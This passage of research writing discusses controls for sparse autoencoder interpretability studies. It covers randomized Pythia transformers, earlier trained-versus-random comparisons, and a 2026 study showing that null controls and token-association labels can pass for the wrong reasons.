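Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the model's weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the learned token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the other weights. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training.

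In many settings, the SAEs had similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores on trained and random language models. When a further control gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the interpretability scores fell to about chance. The random models' scores therefore probably depend on each token keeping the same embedding. However, latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few.

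Two earlier studies, both cited by Heap and colleagues, found a larger gap between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated the two in one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to find much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap was also larger in their own smallest models, and that concepts in board games may be less sparse than those in language. They do not claim that SAEs reveal nothing additional in trained models.

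These SAEs were flat, but random transformers would also be a useful control in the crossed design. When all the weights are random, the embeddings for commas and full stops share no learned direction. If a hierarchical dictionary had the same lead over a flat one on this model as on the trained model, the lead would not be evidence that the trained model had learned a general concept of punctuation. Keeping the learned embeddings and randomizing the other weights would test whether the embeddings alone account for the lead. The comparison should use reconstruction error, because a random model predicts text so badly that its downstream loss means little.

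Randomizing a network's weights does not remove every hierarchy, because the network can still carry some of the text's nested patterns into its activations. A better trade-off on both the trained and the randomized network could therefore come from the text itself. Sparse surrogates with shuffled latents would help test that explanation.

### Passing a control

Some tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) considers simplified models of chaotic systems. Researchers often accept such a model if its variables predict their own future. A model that maps every state to zero meets this criterion perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 systems. A parent latent that is always on would likewise satisfy every rule about its children.

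Rejecting such empty cases is not enough. The same study trained flat SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token most over-represented where it fires. The test for this association rejected all 16 artificial latents used as controls. The study then removed the contributions of strongly associated latents and checked whether this made the model worse at predicting the associated token in particular. It did for 45 percent of the latents that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5 percent of controls with similar activity. The association was informative, but the second test did not support the label for more than half of the evaluated latents.

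The 16 artificial latents were also easy to reject, since even noisy copies of real latents kept little of the original association. Gaussian surrogates could also be too easy to reject. Before relying on any of these controls, a researcher should test it on synthetic data with a known tree and on data whose features occur together without being nested. With a useful control, the comparison should show a tree in the first dataset and none in the second.
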